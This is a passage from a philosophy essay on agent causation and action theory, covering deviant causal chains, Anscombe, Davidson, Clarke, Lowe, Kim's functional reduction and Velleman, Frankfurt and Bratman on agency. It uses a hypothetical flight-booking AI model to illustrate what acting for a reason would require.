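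However, it also admits the case of Peacocke's neurophysiologist. As long as the neurophysiologist has decided to match whatever Peacocke intends, he will produce a wave if Peacocke intends to wave and a nod if Peacocke intends to nod. We could add that the chain must not run through a second agent's intentions. This condition mentions an agent, but that may be harmless, because we could describe the second agent's intention as we described the first one's, as a state of some other system that tends to bring about what it represents.

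It is harder to say which links to exclude. Buckareff accepts a reliable brain implant that does the work of a damaged neural pathway, and a team of neuroscientists who have pledged always to help the agent achieve his goals. In the passage he quotes, however, Bishop thinks that the neurophysiologist would remain in charge even if he made it his policy to match Peacocke's intentions. Buckareff does exclude a device that is not an agent if it carries out a person's intentions only when they agree with its designer's. When each of these links works, the movement fits the intention equally well. The links differ in whose purposes they serve, and it is hard to explain that difference without relying on the idea of agency.

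So a condition that doesn't mention agency tends to admit some deviant chain, and excluding that chain tends to bring agency back in. Like the failed translations of "Jones killed his uncle", this counts only against a definition, and in 1978 Davidson described his reduction as "not definitional but ontological". Others were less pessimistic about condition 4. Goldman suggested in 1970 that finding the right kind of causation was a job for science, and Hu (2020) argues in *Reasons-Responsiveness, Action and Control* that a better account of control deflates the problem.

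### Anscombe's question "Why?"

In *Intention*, first published in 1957, Anscombe proposed that acts are intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to them, rather than when they are caused in the right way. O'Brien's *Actions and questions* quotes her as saying that a positive answer to the question in this sense "gives a reason for acting". "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers a question "Why?" but doesn't give a reason of this kind. A person can also reject the question by saying that she didn't know she was doing the act in question. The question may apply even when the only answer is "I just felt like it". The review of *Essays on Anscombe's Intention* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that Anscombe claims only that the question applies, not that it always has an answer.

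Repeating the question "Why?" also reveals an order in what someone is doing. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of a man at a pump. Why is he moving his arm up and down? He is pumping water. Why is he pumping water? He is replenishing the house's water supply. Each answer gives a new description of the same action and explains why he is doing it under the previous description. Anscombe also held that the man knows what he is doing, and for what purpose, without observing himself.

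If someone asked the climber why he let go, he would reject the question, saying that he hadn't meant to and that his nerves had failed him. On this approach, that is enough to show that he did not let go intentionally, so we don't need to trace how his want led him to loosen his grip.

Anscombe acknowledged that explaining "reason for acting" and "action" in terms of each other risks being circular. We cannot learn what action is from her question if only a reason for *acting* counts as an answer. But this is a fault only in an account meant to do without the idea of agency. Hers can also be read as describing how the ideas of acting, giving reasons and asking for them depend on one another.

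Teleological accounts explain an act by the goal the agent directs it towards, and they treat "in order to" as basic. The climber did not loosen his grip in order to be rid of the weight, and a teleologist need not say more about his nerves. A teleologist can add that an agent's goals show in what she would do if things changed. If she is going to the kitchen in order to get a drink, she will turn round when she learns that the drinks are in the garden. Goals also apply more widely than the causal theory's beliefs and desires. In Harry Frankfurt's example, a spider walking across a table directs its legs towards getting to the other side, although few people would credit it with a belief about how to get there. A teleologist also avoids the complaint that the causal theory leaves the agent out, because teleological accounts start from the agent's goal.

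### Two motives for a poisoning

Causal theorists reply that these accounts cannot identify which reason an agent acted on when the agent had more than one. Davidson considers someone who is poisoning Charles and wants both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Either motive would make the poisoning intelligible and answer the question "Why?", and the poisoning would achieve both goals. Yet the poisoner may be acting on only one of them. His own answer doesn't settle which, because, as Davidson points out, he may be wrong, especially if he finds one motive more pleasing.

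A teleologist can answer that the poisoner's reason depends on what he would have done in other circumstances. If he would have spared Charles had Charles been in his way but not in pain, then he acted to save Charles pain. This is a good answer, but it concedes much of what Davidson wanted. It implies that a different motive would have changed what the poisoner did, which is very close to saying that the motive was a cause.

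The answer also fails when the agent has a second motive that would have led to the same act. Suppose the poisoner acts out of pity but, without it, would still have poisoned Charles out of self-interest. A causal theorist can say that pity produced the act while self-interest was idle, like a backup generator when the mains supply is working. The teleologist may have to say that the poisoner directed his act at one goal and not the other, and that nothing further explains the difference.

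This is a strong argument for a causal difference between the two motives, but not a proof. Davidson himself recommended his view only "failing a satisfactory alternative", and someone who treats "in order to" as basic can decline to explain it further. That position is harder to be satisfied with when the agent is a machine whose workings engineers can inspect, because they will want to know which of those workings would make one answer right and the other wrong.

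### What an account must deliver

The cases of the poisoner and the climber show what an account of acting for a reason must do for any system, human or not. The account must distinguish a reason that an agent has from one that it acts on, and the poisoner's case shows that the agent can be mistaken about which is which. The account therefore can't define the operative reason as whatever reason the agent sincerely gives. The climber's case shows that the account must also require the reason to produce the act because it favours that act. The climber's desire favoured letting go, but it opened his hands only because it frightened him, and an equally frightening thought about something else could have done the same.

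Neither requirement involves nerves, muscles or consciousness, so both apply to the flight booking. Suppose a model books the earliest flight whenever a user mentions a meeting, no matter what time the meeting is. The noon meeting then causes the 10:40 booking, since without it the model would have booked the cheaper flight. But if the meeting had been at six in the evening, the model would still have booked the 10:40 flight and wasted her money. So its reason for choosing that flight was not that it would get her there by noon. It may have acted on a cruder reason, that people with meetings want early flights, or for no reason at all.

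To find out, an investigator could move the meeting to the evening and see whether the model switched to the cheaper flight. This would be a better test than deleting the meeting from the request. Here, deleting it would change the booking even though the hour of the meeting made no difference. In a case like the poisoner's, where there is a backup reason, the booking might stay the same even though the meeting was the reason the model acted on. The investigator would also need to know whether the model has internal states that represent the hour of the meeting and the arrival times, and whether the booking depends on how they compare.

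## Ontological reduction and its opponents

Suppose an investigator finds that internal states representing the meeting time and the arrival times produced the booking. One could still ask whether the model's choosing the flight consisted in that process or was something further that accompanied it. The same question arises when Jones kills his uncle and when water dissolves sugar. It is a question of ontology, about what exists and what depends on what, and the failed translations left it open.

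### What the schema leaves out

Clarke starts from the schema for the wrecking ball, in which a substance caused an event *e₂* just in case some event *e₁* involved the substance and caused *e₂*. The schema needs a small repair for cases in which several events involving the substance cause the effect together. A "just in case" statement holds in both directions. Today is Tuesday just in case tomorrow is Wednesday, but neither fact explains the other. So even if every statement about water's dissolving sugar had an exact equivalent about changes in the water, nothing would follow about which kind of causation was basic.

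If claims about substances causing effects can be analysed as claims about events causing them, then substance causation lacks what Clarke calls conceptual fundamentality. It lacks ontological fundamentality only if, in each case, the substance's causing the effect consists in an event's causing it. For example, when a cup of water dissolves a sugar lump, the water's dissolving the lump would consist in certain changes in the water causing the lump to break up.

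Both sides can accept that substances exist and that a person is not a bundle of events. Their dispute also doesn't depend on whether causation itself reduces to something simpler, such as regular patterns. And although a person depends on her cells in a way that they don't depend on her, she, rather than any event in her, might still be what fundamentally causes her arm to rise.

Clarke gives an example that makes failed translations seem less worrying. Suppose that the presence of some water provokes a wizard to dissolve a lump of sugar. An event involving the water causes the sugar to dissolve, but the water does not exercise its own power to dissolve sugar. Requiring that the water's having this power be the cause doesn't help, because the wizard may have been provoked by noticing that power. So "dissolve", as applied to water, raises the same problem of deviant causes as "act" does.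 Yet few people would conclude from this that when water dissolves sugar, something happens beyond the events that chemists describe.

### Realization without translation

Agent causation can be ontologically reduced without translation if events realize it. A grandfather clock, for example, keeps time in virtue of its pendulum's regular swing, which lets the gears advance one tooth at a time. Its keeping time consists in this process and is not a separate activity. Governing gears with a pendulum is one way of keeping time, as being scarlet is one way of being red. Clarke lists these marks of realization and suggests that a defender of event causation could try to show that agent causation has them too. An agent would then cause something in virtue of a process of causation by events, her causing it would consist in that process, and the process would be one way of being a case of agent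 causation.

A quartz watch keeps time by counting the vibrations of a crystal, and a sundial does it with no moving parts. Timekeeping always needs some mechanism, but it can be done by many different ones, which philosophers call multiple realizability. A definition in terms of pendulums would exclude the watch, and a list of every known mechanism would be out of date as soon as someone invented another. If the same holds for a woman waving, an octopus opening a jar and perhaps a machine booking a flight, we shouldn't expect a simple definition of agent causation in terms of nerve signals, even if each case consists in events of some kind.

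John Bishop proposed in 1989 that events realize agent causation. He thought he could also solve the problem of deviant causal chains, though only for worlds containing the sorts of things that natural science recognizes. Clarke points out that philosophers who think the problem has no solution can still accept the proposal. The process by which a climber ordinarily lets go differs from one in which an attack of nerves makes him let go, so the first can suffice for agency even if the second does not and no short formula covers all such cases.

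That makes the view coherent but doesn't show that it's true. Someone who believes that the agent makes a further contribution can accept everything a physiologist reports and still deny that it suffices for the agent's causing her arm to rise. Clarke's presentation of the view also relies on his assumption that the explanation stops at events. Some philosophers hold that causation by events itself consists in causation by substances, which would make substances fundamental.

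### Substances as the real causes

Lowe maintains, in a sentence that Clarke quotes, that "all causation is fundamentally substance causation". In his book *Personal Agency* (2008) he reverses the reduction:

*Event e₁ caused event e₂ if and only if e₁ consisted in one substance's acting in some way, e₂ consisted in a substance's acting in some way, and the first substance, by acting as it did, caused the second to act as it did.*

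"Acting" here covers any change that a thing undergoes. Gasser, in *Agent-causation and Its Place in Nature*, applies the formula to a bomb and a bridge. The bomb has a disposition to explode, which it exercises when the circumstances are right. The bridge has a disposition to collapse under a strong enough force, and the blast is strong enough, so it collapses. The explosion and the collapse are real events, but on this view they have no causal power and are just what happens when the bomb and the bridge exercise their own powers. Lowe thinks we cite events as causes partly out of ignorance, since we can see that an explosion brought down a bridge without knowing which substances acted on which.

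Lowe's formula is as symmetrical as the one it replaces, so it needs the same kind of addition. In the temple case, Quinn's sacrilegious shove causes a fall, but he does not cause the fall by shoving sacrilegiously. This gives some support to the claim that the concept of a thing causing something comes first. The ontological claim needs separate support, which its defenders usually look for in causal powers. Gasser argues that because electrons apparently have no inner structure, their charge and spin are dispositions with no deeper basis. If there are irreducible powers, it seems natural to attribute their effects to the things that have them.

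However, the existence of irreducible powers isn't by itself a reason to think that substances are causes. As Clarke notes, the causes might still be the things that have the powers, the powers themselves, or the states of having them. Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum agree with Lowe that causation is the exercise of irreducible powers, but they hold that the causes are properties.

In a passage that Clarke quotes from *Action, Knowledge, and Will* (2015), John Hyman suggests that each party to the dispute sees only "one side of a symmetric relation". On his view, events become causes only by taking part in the action of agents, and agents can exercise their powers only through events. Hyman uses "agent" for anything capable of causing change, including wasps and soap. His view rules out realization, which is a one-way dependence. It also denies agents the independence that Chisholm wanted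 for them, since a man who could exercise his power only through events could not cause a brain event all by himself.

### Powers that only agents have

Timothy O'Connor gives agents a distinctive power. In his earlier work he claimed fundamental causation only for agents, although Clarke lists his later work among the views on which all causation is fundamentally by substances. His essay *Agent Causation* describes people as "not wholly moved movers". Buckareff's *How Does Agent-Causal Power Work?* explains how this power is supposed to operate. A ball's roundness makes it roll on a hard floor and leave a hollow in a soft surface, whereas an agent's power enables her to form an intention to satisfy a desire or reach a goal, without favouring one intention over another. When she decides freely, she could use the same power to decide the other way.

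On this account, the agent causes her intention, and her reasons "structure" her power to do so rather than producing the intention themselves. They give each possible decision a probability greater than zero and less than one, which shifts as circumstances and her state of mind change. The content of her intention, to do A for the sake of some goal G, shows which reason she acted on. This answers part of the complaint that an agent-cause would act without reasons. It also means that a complete account of a decision mentions many events, although only the agent produces the decision.

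Buckareff thinks that, on this account, the agent is not a separate cause. When salt meets water, the salt's solubility and the water's power to dissolve salt together produce brine. In the same way, he argues, the agent's special power and her reasons together produce an intention. She can cause the intention only because she has these properties, so their joint operation is the whole cause. He supports this with an exclusion argument, on which a complete cause leaves nothing for another cause to contribute. He agrees with Bishop that nobody can analyse the *concept* of agent causation in other terms, and claims only that properties of the agent do the causing.

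Defenders of agent causation reply that powers belong to things. Salt dissolves in water because it is soluble, but the salt is what dissolves. They say that describing a power as producing an intention treats a feature of the agent as a little agent. Gasser adds that a property is a way a substance is, so we can separate the two only in thought. This is a fair answer to anyone who pictures the agent as an inert object with properties attached. But if the agent and her properties are inseparable, it is hard to see how "she caused it through her power" describes a different fact from "her having and exercising that power caused it". The reply blocks a reduction to properties but does not show that the agent is more fundamental than they are.

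Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, starts with animals and with people pacing a room or jiggling a foot, often for no particular reason, rather than with decisions. She argues that causal theorists can count these as actions only by supplying beliefs and desires that seem artificial. She also suspects that their analysis presupposes the agent it is meant to explain. They analyse action as a *bodily* movement with the right causes, but only some things have bodies, and to think of something as having a body is arguably already to think of it as an agent that controls one. Beliefs and desires are also states *of* somebody, and she doubts that we understand what it would mean for those states, rather than the agent, to produce an action.

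These are good reasons to doubt that anybody can define action in terms of events, but they concern our understanding of movements and beliefs. Someone who thinks that events realize agency can agree that we recognize a body by thinking of its owner, and still hold that the owner's control over it consists in events. Steward also makes the bolder claim that agency cannot exist if the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If she is right, no deterministic process could realize agency, though events that cause a movement without guaranteeing it still might.

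### What "the agent caused it" adds

Chisholm himself raised one of the hardest objections to fundamental agent causation. Suppose a man causes a brain event A, and no event in him brings A about. Every event in this case could also occur in a case where A simply happens, so it is unclear what "the agent caused A to happen" adds to "A happened". Chisholm connects this difficulty with Aristotle's prime mover, whose activity is nothing beyond the motion it produces. He also quotes the scholastic philosopher Suárez, who held that an action is "nothing but the effect as it flows from the agent".

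Chisholm's reply, again, is that we can say nothing more informative about what "B caused A" adds to "B happened and then A happened".

Whether the comparison is fair depends on what causation is. On one view, which Gasser traces to Hume, the world is a mosaic of separate events, and causation is a matter of how they are arranged. Those who hold this view can say that "B caused A" adds a claim about a pattern, roughly that events like B are regularly followed by events like A. If an agent causes A without doing anything to cause it, there is no event to fit into such a pattern. Other philosophers think that causes really produce their effects and that production cannot be explained in simpler terms. They cannot fairly demand that Chisholm explain agent causation, and O'Connor built his earlier theory on this point by treating agent causation and event causation as two species of production.

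Whether or not anyone can define causation, an agent's supposed contribution is harder to detect than that of a spark or a shove. We can often find evidence that B caused A by preventing B and seeing whether A still occurs. But we can't remove an agent without also removing his brain, and if we leave him there and vary only what happens in him, we are studying events.

### Why the effect came when it did

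In 1934 the philosopher C. D. Broad raised an objection about timing. Quinn existed for years before he shoved his friend in the temple, so his existence cannot explain why the friend fell then and not a week earlier. Broad asked how anything could be determined to happen at a certain date if its total cause had no date. Events have dates, but he thought the notion of a date didn't apply to things that simply persist.

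A related concern about timing dates back to at least the eleventh century, when, according to Pasnau, the philosopher Ibn Sīnā insisted that a cause must coincide with its effect. On this view, a builder who has left can't be what keeps a house standing. Strictly speaking, he causes only the motion of the materials, and he does so by his own motion. The requirement forced Ibn Sīnā to count motions and their endings among the causes, though he never claimed that only events are causes.

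Baron-Schmitt (2020), in *Doing*, reconstructs Broad's argument as follows:

1. Something is the total deterministic cause of an effect only if it determines whether and when the effect occurs.
2. Things do not determine whether and when their supposed effects occur.
3. So things are not the total deterministic causes of their supposed effects.

Even if the argument works, it leaves room for things that cause effects without determining them, or that cause them jointly with events. But Baron-Schmitt rejects its first premise, because on most views events don't meet the requirement either. On Davidson's view, for instance, a law and the truth that a shove of a certain kind happened at a certain time together determine the time of the fall; the shove by itself does not. If the premise required only that truths about the cause determine the effect, Quinn would also qualify as a cause, because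 "Quinn shoved him hard at noon" is a truth about Quinn. Gasser similarly replies that a substance causes an effect by exercising its powers, not just by existing.

This reply works well for Quinn, who caused the fall by doing something at noon. Chisholm can't use it as easily, because the man in his example does nothing to cause the brain event. Chisholm can answer that Broad was discussing determined events, while the brain event is undetermined. Gasser compares a spontaneous act to the decay of a radium atom. Once we understand that such atoms decay unpredictably, we stop asking why this one decayed now.

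But that means accepting that nothing explains the timing. O'Connor can do somewhat better, because on his theory events alter the probability of a decision. If a fire alarm rings and a woman decides to leave the building, the alarm helps explain why she decided then. But the alarm is an event, and she had been in the building all morning. Broad was wrong to conclude that a persisting thing cannot be a cause, but he was right that its mere persistence doesn't explain when its effects occur.

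### Goldman's stone

Goldman uses his point about the stone and the window to object to causation by an agent alone. In every other case where a substance causes something, he says, some event or state involving the substance also causes it. Chisholm's man is the exception, because he causes the brain event and no other event does. Goldman thinks we are entitled to be suspicious of this exception until someone explains it.

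Baron-Schmitt can accept the generalization about stones but deny that it favours events. If things always cause effects by doing something, then whenever a thing causes an effect, its doing something is an event that also causes the effect, whichever kind of causation is fundamental. He argues that the causal role of the stone's striking the glass derives from that of the stone.

Baron-Schmitt answers an apparent regress in his view by holding that some doings are not themselves causings. The regress arises because if I cause a sign to fall by kicking it, and kicking it means causing my foot to touch it, I must have done something else to cause that, and so on. In his example of a doing that ends the regress, Medusa's head petrifies Atlas by reflecting light into his eyes, and it does that by entering his line of sight, which is only a movement. Baron-Schmitt also cites Bradford Skow's example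 of an electron that pulls on the Earth, but not by doing anything else, and whose pull need not move the Earth.

None of this removes the anomaly for Chisholm, whose man does nothing to cause the brain event. Baron-Schmitt uses the term "basic" causing for causing something without doing anything further, and suggests that critics would do better to attack this idea than the general idea that things are causes. In the abstract of *Doing* he says that freedom based on agent causation needs basic causing, but his chapter on agency questions whether believers in such freedom should insist on it. An event can cause a decision without determining it, and can help cause it without making the agent's own causing any less fundamental.

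Goldman also objects to leaving events out because we make people responsible for future acts, such as washing the dishes before the guests arrive. He argues that this makes little sense if nothing a person plans or intends has any bearing on what she will do. O'Connor can reply that a person's intention to wash the dishes makes her more likely to do it. That probably justifies asking her, but it gives events a large part in explaining an agent's actions, even on a theory designed to keep events from producing them.

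### Settling an undetermined decision

Derk Pereboom thinks that if events alone were causes, nobody could be responsible for an undetermined decision. He imagines a woman whose moral motives favour a decision and whose self-interest favours refraining, with the two exactly balanced. Events in her make the decision about 50% probable, and no other cause is involved. He concludes that nothing settles whether she makes the decision, and therefore that she doesn't settle it. He thinks the case lacks an agent who causes the decision fundamentally, as a substance.

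Clarke first offers a simple answer. Nothing before the decision settles whether she will make it. Then she makes it, and in making it she settles the matter. To reject this answer, Pereboom needs a more demanding sense of "settle". He has proposed that an agent settles whether an action occurs only if she causes it for certain reasons. But people who explain agency through events already accept that agents cause things for reasons. If Pereboom adds that her causing it must be *fundamental*, they will want an argument for the addition. Clarke constructs one for him, partly from remarks in their correspondence:

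- **P1.** An agent's settling whether she makes a certain decision is a matter of her causing something.
- **P2.** If her causing it consists in causation by events or states, then she settles the matter only if those prior events or states settle it.
- **P3.** When the decision is undetermined, no prior events or states settle it, because they leave a significant chance that she will not make it.
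- **C.** So if her causing consists in causation by events or states, it does not give her the power to settle an undetermined decision.

Clarke accepts P1 for the sake of argument and thinks P3 is indisputable. P2 also looks plausible, since it is natural to think that if an agent's causing something is nothing over and above what the events do, she can't settle anything the events leave open.

He rejects P2 by distinguishing the events that do the causing from their causing something. If a spark has an even chance of igniting some gas, the spark doesn't settle whether there will be a fire, but its igniting the gas does. Now suppose that to decide is to cause oneself to have an intention, and that the woman's causing this consists in events, such as her having certain motives, causing the intention. Her motives don't settle whether she decides, because they might have been present without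 causing the intention. But when they do cause it, she decides, and in deciding she settles the question. Her settling it is realized by the motives' causing the intention, not by the motives alone.

This defeats the argument as long as "settle" means only to resolve a question conclusively. But in that sense the spark's igniting the gas also settles whether there will be a fire, and Pereboom wants a kind of control that makes someone deserve blame. Clarke concedes that he hasn't shown how events could provide such control. Imagine a world exactly like ours up to the moment of decision, in which the woman decides the other way. The difference between the two worlds looks like luck, even if she causes each decision fundamentally, as a substance. Adding a fundamental agent therefore doesn't remove the problem without further argument.

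In making this objection, Pereboom also concedes a good deal about action in general. Velleman had complained that on the standard account nobody really does anything, but the woman in Pereboom's example makes a decision even though events are the only fundamental causes. If so, deciding doesn't require fundamental agent causation, and at most a certain kind of responsibility does. In 2015 Pereboom went further and argued that our experience of acting supports fundamental agent causation in action generally. Clarke doubts that experience could favour it over agent causation that consists in events. A person may feel that she, and not some event, is raising her arm, but the feeling doesn't reveal what her raising it consists in.

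### Solvents and computers

Someone might still argue that every action requires fundamental causation by an agent. Clarke asks why. If the reason is peculiar to action, then agents are an exception in a world where events or states otherwise do the causing, and so large an exception needs a strong argument. If the reason is that all substances cause fundamentally, then action provides no special evidence for that claim. A "disappearing solvent" argument should work just as well, on the ground that if only events dissolve the sugar, the water plays no part in dissolving it.

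Lowe's view therefore makes agents fundamental causes by making everything a fundamental cause. This includes water that dissolves sugar, a vending machine that drops a can, and a man whom a crowd pushes through a window, since he breaks the glass by hitting it. A computer that runs the booking model would fundamentally cause the booking, whether the model compared arrival times or just took the first flight listed. Showing that the computer fundamentally caused the booking would not show whether the model had chosen a flight, or why.

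It isn't clear that the model would be the cause, because it seems more like a pattern that many machines can carry at once than like a substance. If only substances are fundamental causes, "the model booked the flight" might be true only because a machine running the model booked it, just as a recipe makes good bread only because bakers follow it.

Something further must therefore distinguish agents from other substances. One candidate is basic causing, or causing something without doing anything else, which Chisholm attributed to people when they act responsibly. But it is unclear why this should bring a system any closer to acting for a reason. A thing that could produce random twitches in this way would meet the condition without having any purpose.

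Having a body is another candidate. Steward says that no clock, computer or mobile phone "has" a body, and that only things with bodies are true agents. This would exclude the booking model, but it is less clear whether it would exclude a robot that moves about and protects itself from damage. Gasser cites research in which nine-month-old infants showed distress when a robot moved by itself, apparently because they don't expect inanimate objects to do that. The finding suggests that infants already connect agency with living things that move themselves, but it can't show that the connection is correct. Gasser also allows that some animals may turn out to be mere stimulus-response mechanisms.

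The most promising mark of an agent is the capacity to act purposively, which is already part of the definition of agent causation. O'Connor treats the power to form intentions in pursuit of a goal as irreducible. But as Buckareff points out, a causal theorist can also credit agents with a goal-directed power, and explain it by their more basic dispositions, including their capacity to respond to reasons. A cup of water has no such capacity, whether or not it fundamentally causes the sugar to dissolve. Lowe and his opponents could agree on what a computer would need to have that capacity and still disagree about whether the computer or the events in it fundamentally caused the booking.

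## Functional reduction

Philosophers often try to explain a capacity, such as acting purposively, by first saying what it does and then looking for whatever does it. They call this method functional reduction. Kim described it in general terms, and David Velleman had already used much the same approach to look for the agent in a person's mind.

### Genes and DNA

Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, illustrates the method with the gene, in what he admits is an idealized example.

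1. Define the thing by its causal role. A gene is whatever mechanism passes characteristics on from parents to offspring.
2. Find what plays the role. After many years of research, biologists found that DNA molecules do.
3. Explain how it plays the role. Molecular biologists can describe how DNA codes and transmits genetic information.

In general form, the definition in step 1 reads:

*A system has E if and only if it has some property P such that certain conditions C cause P, and P causes certain effects F.*

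Here *P* stands for a lower-level property, such as a property of molecules or nerve cells. If *E* is pain, *C* might be tissue damage and *F* might be wincing and groaning. If a neural state *N* has this cause and these effects in human beings, then anyone in *N* is in pain, and there is nothing more to explain about why *N* and pain occur together.

Kim offers the pain example only as a supposition, because he doubts that anyone can define how pain feels by what pain does. He is more hopeful about defining perceiving, reasoning and using information to guide behaviour in this way. Engineers have arguably built devices that do these things, but he thinks nobody knows where to begin designing one that has feelings. Acting for a reason looks more like using information than like being in pain, unless it also requires feeling something.

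With a functional definition of pain, a scientist who knew everything about the brain could deduce that people are in pain whenever they are in N, by checking whether N has the right causes and effects. Without the definition, she could not deduce this law from her knowledge of the brain. Researchers might still discover it as a correlation, but a dualist who believes that God coordinates minds and brains could accept that correlation.

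Functional reduction doesn't require translating "gene" into the language of chemistry. The definition specifies a role and leaves open what fills it, so people could talk about genes before they had heard of DNA. The definition also doesn't have to preserve everything speakers mean by the word. Kim allows scientists to redefine a property and to let their discoveries guide which facts about it they treat as defining. Chisholm's translation test, by contrast, allowed no change of meaning.

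Functional reduction shares one restriction with translation. Endicott (2023), in *Functional Reduction with a Third Step*, reports that Kim later required the premises of a reductive explanation not to mention the thing being explained. If we could describe the agent's role only as "whatever does the choosing", the explanation would still depend on the idea of agency even after we found what plays that role.

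Kim argues from the definition that each case of *E* is a case of one of the properties that realize it. His argument relies on causal powers. If a system has *E* because it has some lower-level property *Q*, then its having *E* on that occasion can cause exactly what its having *Q* can cause. One could object that these are still two things, because having some property or other that fills *E*'s causal role is not the same as having *Q* in particular. Kim replies that nobody could detect the difference.

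The realizers of *E* differ so much in what they cause, however, that he thinks *E* in general has no place in scientific laws and may be only a useful concept. Esfeld, Sachse and Soom (2011) object that this deprives the higher-level theory of its scientific standing. They propose dividing the functional property into subtypes that each match one type of realizer. The question about agents doesn't depend on who is right, because an ontological reduction concerns each case separately and needs no law that covers people, octopuses and machines alike.

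The third step is easy to neglect, and Endicott argues that it usually means taking the thing apart. A body of water expands when it freezes because its molecules bond into an open structure, which partly collapses when heat breaks some of the bonds. No single molecule expands. He contrasts this with trying to explain how a machine moves its arms by saying that it contains another machine that moves them, which in turn contains a third. Adding more machines doesn't explain how the arms move. Similarly, an inner agent who decides on behalf of the outer one wouldn't explain how the decision is made.

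### Velleman's missing agent

In his 1992 paper "What Happens When Someone Acts?", Velleman set out to find "an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". He started from Davidson's theory, which he called the standard story. In this story, a desire and a belief cause an intention, which causes the body to move, "but nobody—that is, no person—does anything", and the person is only the place where these events happen.

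As Clarke points out, the complaint is milder than it sounds, because Velleman conceded that the standard story gives sufficient conditions for action. He thought it left out what he called full-blooded human action. In one of his examples, a man meets an old friend to settle a minor difference, loses his temper and ends the friendship. He realizes only later that he had wanted to end it for weeks. His desire and belief caused what he said, so according to the standard story he acted. But he might reasonably say that it was his resentment speaking, not he. *Agency and Alienation*, a 2004 paper by Jennifer Hornsby, mentions other cases that interested Velleman, such as an addict who injects heroin while knowing it would be better not to.

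When people act wholeheartedly, they can consider their motives, reject some and side with others, and this makes a difference to what they do. Velleman looked for a mental state that has this effect. His proposal fits Kim's three steps:

1. The agent's role is to review the motives for acting and to add force to those that come out best.
2. A desire to act in accordance with reasons plays this role.
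3. It does so by adding its own strength to whichever motive seems to provide the better reason.

Suppose a smoker's craving has a strength of 5 and her wish to stay healthy has a strength of 4. With only these motives, she would smoke. But if she thinks her health is the better reason, and her desire to act in accordance with reasons has a strength of 2, that desire adds to her wish to stay healthy, which then outweighs the craving by 6 to 5. If the craving had a strength of 10, she would smoke, and could truthfully say that it had overpowered her. The example shows how one more desire could do what we describe as the agent's taking sides, though real desires don't come in such neat units.

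Velleman called this desire "functionally identical to the agent". He meant that it performs the functions we attribute to the person, not that a person is a desire. Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, nevertheless groups Velleman with philosophers who identify the agent with some privileged set of mental states. Wallace, in *Agency: Let's Mind What's Fundamental*, describes such states as proxies for the agent, which fits Velleman's wording better.

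Velleman chose the desire to act in accordance with reasons to play the agent's role. The agent reviews motives, so a motive that the agent could review and reject can't play that role. This desire seems impossible to reject in that way, because anyone who wonders whether to give it up is looking for a reason to do so, and is therefore already acting on it.

However, "a desire to act in accordance with reasons" could mean a desire to act for *some* reason or a desire to act for the *best* reason. It is hard to see how someone could lose the desire to act for some reason and still be an agent, but there is a reason to smoke and a reason to stay healthy, so this desire can't settle which one a person acts on. A desire to act for the best reason could settle it, but people can lose that desire and still act. A man in despair may do whatever is least trouble, without caring whether it is best.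 Velleman needs a single desire that nobody can lose and that also settles which motive a person acts on.

He may have thought that his account of reasons supplied one. On that account, reasons are considerations that make an act intelligible to the agent, so the desire is to do what makes sense to oneself. This helps, because one act can make more sense than another. But if the smoker has given in every evening for years, giving in again tonight may make perfect sense to her.

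### Frankfurt's desires and Bratman's policies

Frankfurt proposed that a desire about desires plays the agent's role. An addict may want a drug and also want not to act on that desire. If he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt thinks, he is a "helpless bystander" to the forces that move him. Someone who wants to be moved by the desire he acts on identifies with it, which makes the act fully his own. Gary Watson objected that a person can be just as alienated from a desire about desires, and that adding a third desire about the second only postpones the problem. He suggested that the person's values play the role instead. Velleman replied that people can be alienated from their values too, as may happen to someone who no longer wants to live by the rules of a strict childhood.

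Michael Bratman assigns the role to policies. According to Hornsby's *Agency and Actions* (2004), Bratman contrasts actions that the agent governs with the "merely motivated" behaviour of children who cannot yet deliberate about what they ought to do. A special kind of policy causes the governed action, namely a policy of treating a certain end as a reason when deliberating, and of doing so because of this very policy. A woman might have a policy of giving weight to her health but none to her wish to get even with a colleague. Bratman also thinks that a person's identity over time consists largely in overlapping psychological ties. A policy helps create such ties by connecting what the woman decides on Monday with what she does on Friday, which gives it a better claim to be hers than a passing desire about desires has.

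Hornsby doubts that ordinary people have such policies. A considerate person responds to other people's feelings, but she probably doesn't have a policy of treating those feelings as reasons because of that very policy. If she had a policy, it would more likely be "Be considerate". Hornsby also thinks it odd that someone's self-determination should begin whenever one of these policies causes an action, when so much of what a self-determined person does is mundane. Bratman could answer that a policy may shape what people do without coming to mind, as the habit of driving on the left does. This makes it less odd for ordinary actions to count as self-determined, but it isn't evidence that people have the policies he describes.

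A person could have all three kinds of state. The desire Velleman describes helps her choose between motives, her desires about desires determine which motives she welcomes, and her policies keep her deliberation consistent from one day to the next. So perhaps several states working together play the agent's role, rather than any single one. Kim's method allows for this, since a whole mechanism can play a role.

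### Alienation

Someone can probably be alienated from any state a philosopher selects to play the agent's role, a general point that Wallace attributes to Christopher Franklin. For example, a woman who needed a justification for everything might be unable to join a dance without first working out whether it was worthwhile, and might experience her own reasonableness as a compulsion. She would be alienated from the desire that is supposed to play her role.

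Velleman could reply that she has a reason to want to change, since she keeps missing the dance. In rebelling against the desire to act in accordance with reasons, she would be acting on it. But this shows only that she can't deliberate without the desire, just as she can't deliberate without oxygen. It doesn't show that the desire represents her.

Wallace therefore stops looking for a special state and proposes that a process makes someone fully the agent of an act only if it is causally sensitive to the rest of that person's psychology. His example is a man with a compulsion to check that the gas stove is off. The compulsion gets its strength partly from the man's concern for his family, and on his way to the stove he can avoid dropping a hot pan on the cat. But he would check whether or not he valued, wanted or approved of checking, so he isn't fully the agent of the check, even on days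 when he doesn't feel alienated from it. Wallace says the same of Davidson's climber, whose fear loosens his grip regardless of most of what he thinks.

Wallace calls this a sketch, and it needs at least one qualification. A father who sees his child step into the road runs after her, and hardly anything else he wants or values could stop him. Few people would say that this makes the act less his own. But he would stop if he saw that the child was safe, whereas a compulsive checker may go back to a stove that he knows is off. Sensitivity to relevant facts may matter more than sensitivity to as many of one's attitudes as possible. This qualification would bring Wallace's view close to that of John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a responsible act comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons. They add that the agent must have made this mechanism his own by taking responsibility for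 it.

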